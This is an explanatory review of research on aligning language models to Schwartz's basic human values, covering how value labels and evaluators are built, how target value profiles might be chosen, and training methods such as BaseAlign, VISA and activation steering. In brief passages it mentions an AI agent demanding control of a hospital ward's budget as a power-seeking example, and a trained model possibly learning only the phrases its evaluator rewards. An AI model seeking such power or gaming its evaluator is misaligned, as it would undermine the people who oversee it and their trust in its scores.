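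The team then rescaled the intensities to run from −10 to 10 and compared them with the direct ratings.

| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree on support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Support or opposition matches human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Order of two texts matches human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

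Ranking helps because a model that tends to give high ratings can still put texts in the right order. The last two rows probably make both methods look better than they are, because the human labels come from Qiu and colleagues, who mostly left out disputed situations. In a separate study with 25 people, the database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for ratings by four individual models.

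Researchers can use the database of scored texts to measure new responses. A model ranks the new response against five texts with known scores and does this three times, with different texts each time. The program then estimates only the new response's intensity. This takes more computation than asking for a single number.

Rankings alone cannot show where support for a value ends and opposition begins, because adding 5 to every θ changes none of the probabilities. The team set zero at the average of the texts collected for each value, which is a reasonable neutral point only because they roughly balanced supporting and opposing texts. They also fitted each value separately, so a 6 for benevolence and a 6 for security do not mean that a response supports both equally. This makes the scores harder to use in a target profile with several values.

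Ranking also can't correct an error that all the models share. If they all classify a plea for equal rights as kindness to friends, they will consistently rank it high on benevolence.

The team's other tool represents how closely values are related. It is an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For the training data, seven language models voted on where each text belonged, first among broad groups of values and then among narrower ones. A category won with five votes or a lead of two. The models could also vote "neutral", and people decided the remaining cases. The embedding model was then trained to give similar lists to texts that support the same value, or that oppose it.

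With such an embedding, confusing caring with tolerance can count as a smaller mistake than confusing it with dominance. The embedding reproduced the hierarchy of values over 20% better than two existing embeddings. This shows that it learned the hierarchy labels well, but those labels came largely from language models' votes and could be wrong.

### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these problems before training a model. The most useful check is probably a table of directed errors like the one for the Russian texts. People label about 100 texts per value without seeing the labeling model's answers, and the developer counts how often the model replaces each value they chose with each of the others. With 100 texts, an error rate of 30% has a margin of about nine percentage points either way, so it can be distinguished from 3%. The check should use the same model and prompt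 that will label the real data.

The table also shows which labels to review. If the model often labels universalism as benevolence, reviewers can start with the texts it labelled benevolence where universalism was its second or third choice. Chetvergov and colleagues found that when a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the correct value was among its next two choices 87.5% of the time.

Labellers also need to be able to abstain, with separate options for "none" and "can't tell". The Russian annotators had to choose a value for every text, even if none fitted. While selecting the texts, the researchers let one of their two models, GPT-4.1-mini, answer "none", which it did for 12% to 31% of texts, depending on the value the other model had proposed.

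Developers can keep each annotator's answer instead of only the majority's. If two people label a text as benevolence and one as universalism, the dataset can record two-thirds and one-third, and the evaluator can learn to predict those shares. With only two or three annotators, the shares are rough, and a careless answer looks the same as a thoughtful minority view. Asking annotators for a short reason, at least where they disagree, would help tell the two apart.

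## Deciding which values a model should be given

Before training a model, a developer needs a target profile, which is the value vector the model will learn to match. Someone has to decide, for example, whether that profile favours security over self-direction. Accurate labels can't settle this, because they show only which values a response supports.

### From what people value to what AI should value

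One argument seems to settle the matter quickly:

1. People hold the ten basic values.
2. AI systems should have human values.
3. Therefore, AI systems should have the ten basic values.

Premise 1 is true only in a weak sense. In most of the literate societies that psychologists have sampled, people distinguish the ten motives, but they don't necessarily endorse all ten. Schwartz's first questionnaire even lets respondents mark an item as contrary to their values.

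In premise 2, "human values" can mean the values people hold or the values worth holding. If it means the values worth holding, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a survey can't show that a value is worth holding. If it means the values people hold, the argument is valid, but premise 2 is then a moral claim that needs its own defence.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the values people hold can by themselves establish which values a machine should have. They start from the principle in moral philosophy that a conclusion about what ought to be never validly follows from purely descriptive premises. For example, "few people tell the truth" does not imply that lying is ethical. They accept that adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but they consider it a bad premise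 because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want all the values they see in others, so they would hardly want machines to have them.

The point about cheating applies less to Schwartz's surveys than to systems that imitate behaviour, because respondents rate their ideals. Someone who cheats on their taxes may sincerely rate honesty as very important. But people can also have bad ideals, and may rate authority over others as the guiding principle of their lives.

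Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" if it copies facts about people, including their survey answers. They prefer "anchored" alignment, which ties a system to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to an armed man who is looking for your spouse. People also disagree about which anchors are right, so this approach improves the debate over values but doesn't settle it.

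Facts about values remain useful in an anchored system. In some parts of the world, drivers push into moving traffic, and other drivers expect this and make room. A self-driving car needs data on this custom to determine whether pushing in is acceptable, but the requirement to keep other people safe doesn't come from the custom. Similarly, a chatbot can use the fact that a user puts tradition first to give better advice, whether or not the developer wants the chatbot to promote tradition.

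Power and hedonism are the hardest of the ten values to defend as goals for a model. A model that seeks power for itself is a standard worry in AI safety, and pleasure is an odd goal for a chatbot. But people ask chatbots how to get promoted and where to spend a lazy weekend, and a model that treated these aims as worthless would give poor advice.

A model can "have" a value by pursuing it on its own behalf or by helping users who care about it. A value vector doesn't separate the two. A reply that helps a nurse apply to run her ward could get +1 for power, and so could a message in which an AI agent demands control of the ward's budget. A developer who rewards the career advice may therefore also be rewarding the demand.

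Kim and colleagues would probably treat power and hedonism differently, because they consider happiness valuable in itself and money valuable only as a means. On that view, a model could support people's enjoyment for its own sake, but their wealth only as far as it serves something else.

### Values that evolution explains

Yao and colleagues favour Schwartz's values partly because these values come from universal requirements of human life. Some philosophers draw almost the opposite conclusion from the origins of our values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines their arguments and what they mean for AI.

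According to a debunking argument, natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were morally right, so our finding them compelling is little evidence that they are right. Similarly, suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

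Some of these arguments target all moral values and others only a few. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Applied to Schwartz's list, their argument would count against power but not universalism. It is less clear whether it would count against hedonism, because people may know from experience that pleasure is good, whatever role pleasure played in evolution.

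The same reasoning could be used against benevolence, since caring for relatives and allies helped our ancestors. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system that learned to discard tribal attitudes might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

Debunking arguments are very controversial. Some critics object that they would discredit too many of our other beliefs. Others hold that moral facts depend on human attitudes, which would make those attitudes less likely to miss the truth. But Dale and Saad point out that even a doubtful debunking argument can reasonably lower our confidence in a value. They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response, since a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while people can usually correct a delay.

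The debunking arguments support the modest conclusion that we have little reason to include a value in a model's target profile just because it is universal and we can explain why.

### A list as a set of coordinates

Defenders of basic values can reply that a value taxonomy describes possible targets without recommending one. A developer can use the ten values to specify a target with power at −1, 0 or +1. The surveys then need to establish only that the dimensions are meaningful, not which values a model should have. The method of Yao and colleagues works this way, because developers can change the target without retraining the value evaluator.

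This is a good reply to the objection about "is" and "ought", since a coordinate system doesn't specify what is right. But it also means accepting that the theory gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

The reply assumes that researchers can build the method first and choose the values later. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI lab DeepMind, calls this the "simple thesis" in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He separates the technical question of how to make a system follow given values from the normative question of which values to give it, but he doubts that the two are independent. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which suits moral theories that add up good consequences. Rights are harder to build in because they rule out some acts however much good those acts would do.

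A target profile of ten value scores cannot specify that a model must never do something. Yao and colleagues score a response by how far its value vector is from the target. A reply that endangers someone and a harmless restaurant tip can therefore get the same score if each misses the target on one value.

### Four ways to set the weights

Yao and colleagues suggest that a model's target values could come from experts, a national survey or a user's own questionnaire. Ye and colleagues add another source, the preference pairs that developers already use for training.

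| Source of the target | Why a developer might use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | They can think through the consequences and explain their choice | They impose their own views on everyone else |
| National survey averages | They take a whole population into account | The average may fit few people, and majorities can be unjust |
| The user's own questionnaire | It respects the user's choice | The profile may harm the user or other people |
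| Preference pairs | They record choices between actual responses | A narrow majority can produce an extreme target |

### Targets chosen by experts

For their main experiment, Yao and colleagues chose the target themselves, setting security, conformity, benevolence, universalism and achievement to 1 and the other five values to 0. They picked achievement because it relates to a model's basic capabilities, and the other four because they are associated with safety. In a sample of 500 labelled responses, safe ones typically supported those four values and unsafe ones tended to oppose them.

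The safety labels therefore largely determined which values were selected. Yao and colleagues wanted basic values to replace lists of known risks, which they considered too narrow, but much of that narrowness returns if developers choose the weights by checking which values separate safe responses from unsafe ones. A value that matters only for problems nobody has listed will not correlate with the safety labels, so it will get a weight of 0.

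A target of 0 also discourages the model from supporting a value, because training pulls the model towards the target. A response that supports self-direction is as far from 0 as one that opposes it. In the example of the user whose boss has told them to work through the weekend, the model's encouraging reply got −1 for self-direction. A reply reminding the user that they could say no might get +1, but with a target of 0 it would do no better on that value.

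Setting conformity to 1 also has drawbacks. If a nurse asks whether to report dangerous practices at her hospital against her manager's wishes, a reply that encourages her to report them could score worse on conformity than one that tells her to keep quiet.

A different group of experts might choose better, and they could at least publish their reasons. But knowing how values work doesn't give a psychologist special authority over which ones to promote. Moral philosophers may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ markedly from other people's.

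### National averages and divided populations

Yao and colleagues also derived targets for the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands from the European Social Survey. Security ranks above self-direction in the French target and below it in the Dutch one.

A developer who does this has to turn ratings of importance into marks for support or opposition. Centred scores would be a poor choice for this. Anna, from the earlier example, rated power at 4 out of 6, but her centred score for it is −1. If a developer used her centred scores as a target, the model would learn to oppose something she merely cares less about.

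Averaging causes a separate problem. Suppose a country has 100 people, who rate two values from 1 to 6:

| | Tradition | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 6 | 2 |
| The other 50 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Nobody in this country rated either value a 4, so a model that matches the average of 4 is two points away from every citizen on both values. A country where all 100 people rate both values at 4 would have the same average, but its people would want very different things from a chatbot.

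The median doesn't solve this. If 60 people are in the first group and 40 in the second, the median is 6 for tradition and 2 for self-direction. These are exactly the first group's scores, and the second group's scores don't affect the result.

Real countries rarely split so neatly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a study of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that differed on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Most people's scores clustered around a balanced position, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. A model given the average values would suit many people in these countries but serve large groups poorly. We would expect this because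 individuals within a country differ more than countries do.

Developers could try to match the full distribution of people's answers instead of the average. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses this standard to test prompts that name a country, comparing four models' responses to 101 questions with the distribution of answers that people in each country gave to the World Values Survey. In the divided country above, a model that met this standard would answer like a traditionalist half the time. It would represent the population well, but each user would often get an answer that reflects the other side's values.

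### Training data from individual survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) kept individual differences in the data by turning each person's survey answers into preference pairs. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The survey has questions on topics such as work, family and religion, but it does not measure Schwartz's ten values.

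The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 groups that concern what people ought to do. They dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and background. It wrote realistic requests for advice, each with a response that fitted the person's answers and one that took a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded the responses into chatbot-style replies. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English so that differences in language would not hide differences in values.

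The synthetic examples kept much of the information in the survey. A simple classifier predicted which of five countries a person came from with 89% accuracy using their survey answers, and 78% using the examples written for them. Random guessing would be 20% accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues next used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these models against GLOBE, a different study of culture based on 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored their answers on the same dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original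 model which country the user came from reduced the distance by at most 6.3%.

Much of this reduction seems to come from the survey answers. For India, the researchers also trained a model on the same number of examples written for invented personas instead of real respondents. Those examples reduced the distance by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey-based examples in the same test.

They also recruited 176 people to compare responses without knowing which model wrote them. The figures below are the estimated chances that an evaluator picked the survey-trained model's response.

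| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on the preference data from *Cultivating Pluralism* | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The results for Brazil and the overall 57% are not clearly different from chance. The researchers also used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. That makes differences in values easier to see, so the percentages probably overstate what users would notice in ordinary conversations.

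The evaluators chose the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, which was not necessarily the one they thought was better. This suited the study because the evaluators were younger and more often male than their compatriots, so their own preferences would have been a poor guide to the country's values. But someone can recognise a response as typical of their country and wish that it weren't. The experiment shows that training can make a model more typical, but it doesn't establish whether models should be trained this way.

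Agarwal and colleagues write, "We do not impose our values on the dataset." If a respondent strongly believed that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the data contain replies defending that view. The researchers leave others to decide how to handle such cases, but training on the unfiltered data is also a decision. Gabriel argues that widespread support within a society is not enough to justify a practice that is oppressive or harmful to human life, so developers may need limits that apply everywhere.

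In the experiment, the models' positions on gender equality barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the safety training already in the original model may have limited the change. The five trained models also differed from each other much less than the five countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of training them on comparisons between pairs of responses, raised this to 30%. Even a perfect match to a country would risk stereotyping, since a model that assumes every user in Japan has typical Japanese values will often be wrong.

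### The user's own questionnaire

Giving each user a model with a personal value profile avoids averaging values across people. Yao and colleagues suggest that users could fill in the Schwartz Value Survey and get a model aligned with their answers. The justification is respect for people's choices. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only that user.

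A questionnaire about someone's own life is an odd way to choose a chatbot's values. A mountaineer who gives stimulation the highest rating may want very cautious advice about her pension.

Users' answers may also reflect what they have learned to expect. Gabriel draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities often become reconciled to deprivation. A woman whose family never let her choose her work may rate self-direction low, and a model that matched her profile would encourage her to accept having less choice. People also want things that harm them, through addiction or because they don't know the consequences. Better information would prevent some of these mistakes, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt themselves or someone else.

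### Learning a target from preference pairs

Ye and colleagues derived their target from people's choices between responses. A value evaluator scores both responses in each pair, and a program looks for the target that is as close as possible to the preferred responses and as far as possible from the rejected ones. For a single value, the program finds the number x that minimises

Σ ( |x − w| − |x − l| )

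where w is the preferred response's score on that value, l is the rejected response's score, and the sum runs over all pairs. The sum can only change direction at a score that occurs in the data, so the program tries each of those scores and keeps the best.

Suppose three pairs of responses are scored for security. The preferred response scored 0.8 against 0.2 in pair A, 0.6 against −0.4 in pair B, and 0.2 against 0.6 in pair C.

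| Possible target | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | **−1.2** |

A score of 0.8 has the lowest sum, so it becomes the target for security. It is the highest score in the data, although the preferred responses averaged only 0.53.

This pull towards extremes is a general feature of the formula. For example, judges might compare 100 pairs in which one response supports hedonism (1) and the other has nothing to do with it (0), and prefer the supporting response 51 times. A target of 0 then gives a sum of 51 − 49 = 2, and a target of 1 gives −2. The program therefore sets hedonism to 1, as it would if judges had preferred the supporting response all 100 times. It can choose a middle value if judges prefer moderate responses to those on either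 side.

The program also sets each value separately. If judges prefer bold replies about holidays and careful ones about medicine, the target could be high on both risk-taking and rule-following, which conflict in the researchers' own data. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the training method assumes a single, consistent target.

Preference pairs have an advantage over questionnaires because they show how people react to actual responses. But a choice shows only what the person who made it prefers, not whether a model should share that preference. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others should live, and that some preferences are malicious. If judges choose replies that mock a minority because they enjoy them, those choices will count in training like any others.

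### Fair ways to choose

None of the four sources specifies who is entitled to choose a model's values. Gabriel thinks it is a mistake to look for the one true moral theory and build it into machines, because reasonable people would still disagree with the result and the developer would be imposing it on them. He proposes looking instead for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and discusses three ways to find them.

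One approach is to start from what people already agree on. Many cultures endorse human rights, for different religious and philosophical reasons, and this agreement could supply some minimum standards. It would not supply a full target profile, because a right to physical safety doesn't determine how a chatbot should weigh achievement against leisure. People can also agree on words but mean different things by them. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles mean and how to apply them. Many of the guidelines came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

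Another approach is the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. Someone behind the veil would probably also reject a single value profile for everyone, since they might belong to the minority it doesn't fit.

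People could also vote. A vote gives a decision legitimacy that an expert panel lacks, but voting on value priorities can fail to produce a coherent answer. Suppose three people rank three values:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Security | Self-direction | Benevolence |
| Bruno | Self-direction | Benevolence | Security |
| Chen | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction |

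Two of the three put security above self-direction, two put self-direction above benevolence, and two put benevolence above security. Whichever value the developer ranks first, a majority would prefer a different one. Economists have proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates at least one condition that seems reasonable.

Majorities can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, where delegates voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the right to vote. The men who lost that right had no say in the decision, which suggests that who takes part matters as much as how they vote. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) list groups whose values could count, including a system's users, the organisations that deploy it, the people its decisions affect,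 and vulnerable groups. The user of a tool that ranks job applicants is the employer, so a profile based on users alone would leave out the applicants. Tzeng and Dignum stress that combining these groups' values is a moral and political problem that developers can't solve by optimisation alone.

### Limits on user-chosen profiles

A reasonable compromise is to let users choose a model's values within limits. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. A user could then ask for a model that gives great weight to pleasure, tradition or success, but not for one that helps them stalk a former partner. Yao and colleagues recognise the need for such limits, and warn that people could use their method to align a model with malicious values.

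The limits should become stricter as a system's reach grows. Dale and Saad contrast the personal assistant with a system that could shape humanity's whole future, which should not depend on any one person's preferences. For systems in between, such as those that act for a company or a democratic body, Dale and Saad suggest combining the preferences of the people with a stake in the outcome.

To enforce such limits, developers need separate rules about what the model must not do, and those rules have to take priority over the user's chosen profile. Fixing a few numbers in the profile isn't enough. A minimum for benevolence would not stop a model from helping a friend defraud a stranger, because benevolence concerns the people close to us. A minimum for universalism would help, but the labels don't record how serious a harm is.

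## Training a model towards chosen values

To make a model's responses match a target profile, developers can train the model itself, train a second model to rewrite its responses, or steer the model during use without changing its weights. These methods differ in how much data they need and in how they affect the facts in a response.

### BaseAlign step by step

BaseAlign, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a value evaluator in place of the usual reward model. A training step works like this:

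1. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The evaluator reads the definition of one basic value, the prompt and the response, and returns a score between −1 (opposes) and 1 (supports). It does this ten times, once per value, to produce the response's value vector.
3. A program measures the distance between this vector and the target profile. The reward is that distance with a minus sign:

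   R = −dist(response's value vector, target profile)

4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the response more likely if its reward was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. PPO gives no credit for changing a probability by more than about 20% in one update, which keeps training stable.

The best possible reward is 0, for a response that matches the target on all ten values. Yao and colleagues used the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two vectors differ. In their main target, five values are 1 and the other five are 0. The two answers to "How much do hitmen cost?" compare with it as follows:

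| | Target | Warning and offer of help | Price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Conformity | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other five values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Differences from the target** | | 2 | 4 |
| **Reward** | | −2 | −4 |

Training therefore makes the warning more likely relative to the price.

Counting differences can give odd results, because opposing security lowers the score no more than being unrelated to it. A curt refusal that supports only conformity would also get −4. A reply about the weather, with 0 for every value, would get −5, a lower score than that of the reply quoting the price of a murder.

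Adding up the sizes of the differences would avoid this. The warning would still get −2, but the price range would get −6, below both the curt refusal (−4) and the weather (−5). Yao and colleagues probably did something like this. Their national targets contain fractions, such as 0.48 for self-direction in the United Kingdom. Strictly counting the differences would put almost every response at a distance of ten from such a target, but the distances they report are all below 4.

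The quality of the reward depends on the evaluator, a small language model that gave the right label 87% of the time overall. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for tradition, which few responses involve, to 71% for benevolence, one of the five values in the main target.

### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

Yao and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, on 15,328 adversarial prompts. For comparison, they trained two more copies with ordinary reward models. One reward model learned from people's preferences between the responses used to train the value evaluator, and the other learned from five times as many preferences.

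The BaseAlign model's responses were more harmless than the first copy's and about as harmless as the second's. BaseAlign also reduced helpfulness less than ordinary preference training did. GPT-4, human judges and a separate public reward model all compared the responses, so this result doesn't depend on BaseAlign's own evaluator.

The comparison doesn't establish that training on values takes less labelling than training on preferences. BaseAlign needed fewer responses, but the evaluator learned from ten labels on each response, whereas a preference pair has only one label. Yao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

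They then trained Alpaca-7B towards five other targets and measured how far its responses were from each, before and after training.

| Target | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.00 | 0.51 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 0.83 | 0.79 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.30 | 2.24 | 32% |
| France | 3.38 | 2.52 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 3.17 | 2.41 | 24% |

Benevolence hardly changed. The evaluator scores this value least accurately, so a noisy reward may be the reason, though Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

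The national results are weak evidence that the models learned the values of a particular country. If the distances are sums of differences, the British and French targets are only 0.93 apart, yet the model trained on the British target ended up 2.24 away from it. Much of the improvement could therefore come from values that both countries rate highly, such as benevolence and universalism. There was some sign of national differences, since the models trained for France and the Netherlands ranked security and self-direction in opposite orders, as their targets did.

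All the distances come from the evaluator that also gave the rewards, so a model that had only learned which phrases the evaluator rates highly would score equally well. Alpaca-7B is far weaker than the chatbots people use now, so the experiment doesn't show how a much more capable model would respond to the same training.

Ye and colleagues adapted the method to other lists of values. Developers can reuse the evaluator for a new target, but they must retrain the language model each time, which took about 60 hours on a single graphics processor for Alpaca-7B. That is practical for a few national versions but not for a separate model for every user.

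### Training on survey answers

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler kind of training data, answers to a questionnaire. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, such as one about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. They combined these with differently worded questions to make 16,000 examples, each answered with a number from 1 to 6.

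The researchers first recorded how the original model rated each statement. To weaken the value of security, for instance, they changthe ratings of all the security statements to 1 and kept the model's own ratings for everything else, which discourages the model from lowering every answer. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged model, to give these ratings. Each value had its own adapter.

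In three small open models, the rating of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on statements left out of training, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. This shows that the models learned to answer the questionnaire differently, but they might still give the same advice as before.

To test this, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security would probably side with the writer, so a model trained to give security less weight should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the relevant value and the expected verdicts, and two people who checked 290 of these labels found them mostly reasonable.

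The researchers measured how much probability moved towards the expected verdict. If ten percentage points move from "not in the wrong" to the expected verdict, "in the wrong", the gain is 20 points, because the expected verdict rises by ten and its opposite falls by ten. They compared the survey training with direct preference optimisation and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes.

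| Model | Survey answers | Direct preference optimisation | Activation steering (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The survey answers worked best in all three models, although even a gain of 18.5 means that only about nine points of probability moved from one side to the other. These gains are averages, and the results varied widely between values. Weakening security gave a gain of 60.7 in Qwen3, but weakening conformity moved all three models slightly in the wrong direction.

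Nie and colleagues traced the problem with conformity to the wording of the statements. About three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "rules" or "respect", which describe restraint more than action. After GPT-4o rewrote the statements to describe actions, the gains became positive in all three models. Rewriting statements to describe restraint had the opposite effect, and Qwen3's gain for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8. A statement that expresses a value correctly can therefore still be poor training data.

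The method is also much better at weakening values than at strengthening them. When the researchers set a value's ratings to 6 to strengthen it, instead of 1 to weaken it, the average gain in the intended direction was between 0.6 and 3.6. They suggest that the ratings had little room to rise because the models already rated most values highly.

### Rewriting the response instead

Changing a model's weights can affect what it knows as well as what it values. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the original model untouched and training a second model to rewrite its answers. A detector scores the original answer on the ten values. A translator turns an instruction, such as a request for a more cautious answer, into a change in those scores. Adding this change to the original scores gives the target scores, and the second model rewrites the answer to match them.

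To train the rewriter, Chen and colleagues had it produce eight versions of each answer. Versions with a better reward than the group's average became more likely, and the others less likely. The reward was

R = 1 + cosine similarity to the target + consistency with the original

Cosine similarity measures the proportions between values but not their overall strength. If the target is 1.0 for security and 0.5 for benevolence, a rewrite that scores 0.2 and 0.1 gets the maximum score. The reward therefore controls the mix of values better than their strength. For consistency, another model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, which should catch both invented and missing facts.

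The 45,442 training examples come from the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism*, in which people explained in their own words why they preferred a response. A language model used these explanations when it scored the responses, so the scores reflect some of the reasons that an ordinary preference pair leaves out.

Chen and colleagues compared their rewriter, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, with larger models that received only written instructions. Higher is better in both columns, and 1 is the maximum.

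| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Match with the target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| VISA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, simple instruction | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple instruction | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

VISA's main advantage is that it keeps the original answer's content. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to change the values in advice about prioritising tasks, and it added unrelated remarks about collective well-being and sustainable practices. However, a program that returned the original answer unchanged would score even higher than VISA on consistency. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the unchanged answers match the target values, so it is hard to tell how much the rewriter changes.

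Ordinary training lost far more content than VISA. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate example rewrites, it scored 0.18 for consistency, compared with 0.40 for direct preference optimisation and 0.82 for VISA. They counted a rewrite as successful if it came reasonably close to the target and scored above 0.3 for consistency. VISA succeeded 65% of the time, direct preference optimisation 34% and imitation 8%. The untrained model succeeded 37% of the time, so both ordinary methods made it worse at this task.

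Under VISA's instructions, the rewriter must keep the original answer's core advice and change only how it is framed. This isn't always desirable, because when people ask for advice, their values should often change the recommendation itself. If the original answer recommends buying a particular share, the version for someone who values security still recommends it, but calls the purchase a "calculated move". The share is as risky as before, but the cautious user now has a more appealing reason to buy it.

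### Steering with prompts and activations

Developers can also describe the desired values in the prompt, which needs no training. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested how much to tell a model about its user. They paired 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans with invented requests for advice in which two of Schwartz's 19 refined values conflict.

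Their method picks out the values that matter for the question at hand. A classifier gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program multiplies this by the value's importance to the user. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill:

| Value | Importance to her (centred) | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
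| Personal security | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Tradition | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt would include instructions to emphasise caring and achievement and to give less weight to personal security. Tradition matters to her, but the classifier labelled it irrelevant to this decision.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with several alternatives, including two that go beyond prompting. Activation steering adds a vector to the numbers inside the model while it writes:

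h′ = h + α × a

Here h is the model's internal state, a is the average difference between its states for texts that express a value and texts that don't, and α sets the strength. They also used direct preference optimisation to train an adapter for each value. In the table, the match is the rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values in the response. One language model rated the values and another rated the logic.

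| What the model received | Match with the user | Logic (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The user's full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Using a few relevant values worked better than using the whole profile, and demographic details hardly helped. Adapters and activation steering had a further effect but weakened the logic. For the adapters, this decline was smaller in human evaluations than in automatic ones.

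However, people may barely notice the change in values. When 51 participants rated how strongly responses expressed the selected values, the average was 4.44 out of 6 without personalisation and 4.62 with the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't run this test on the two stronger methods.

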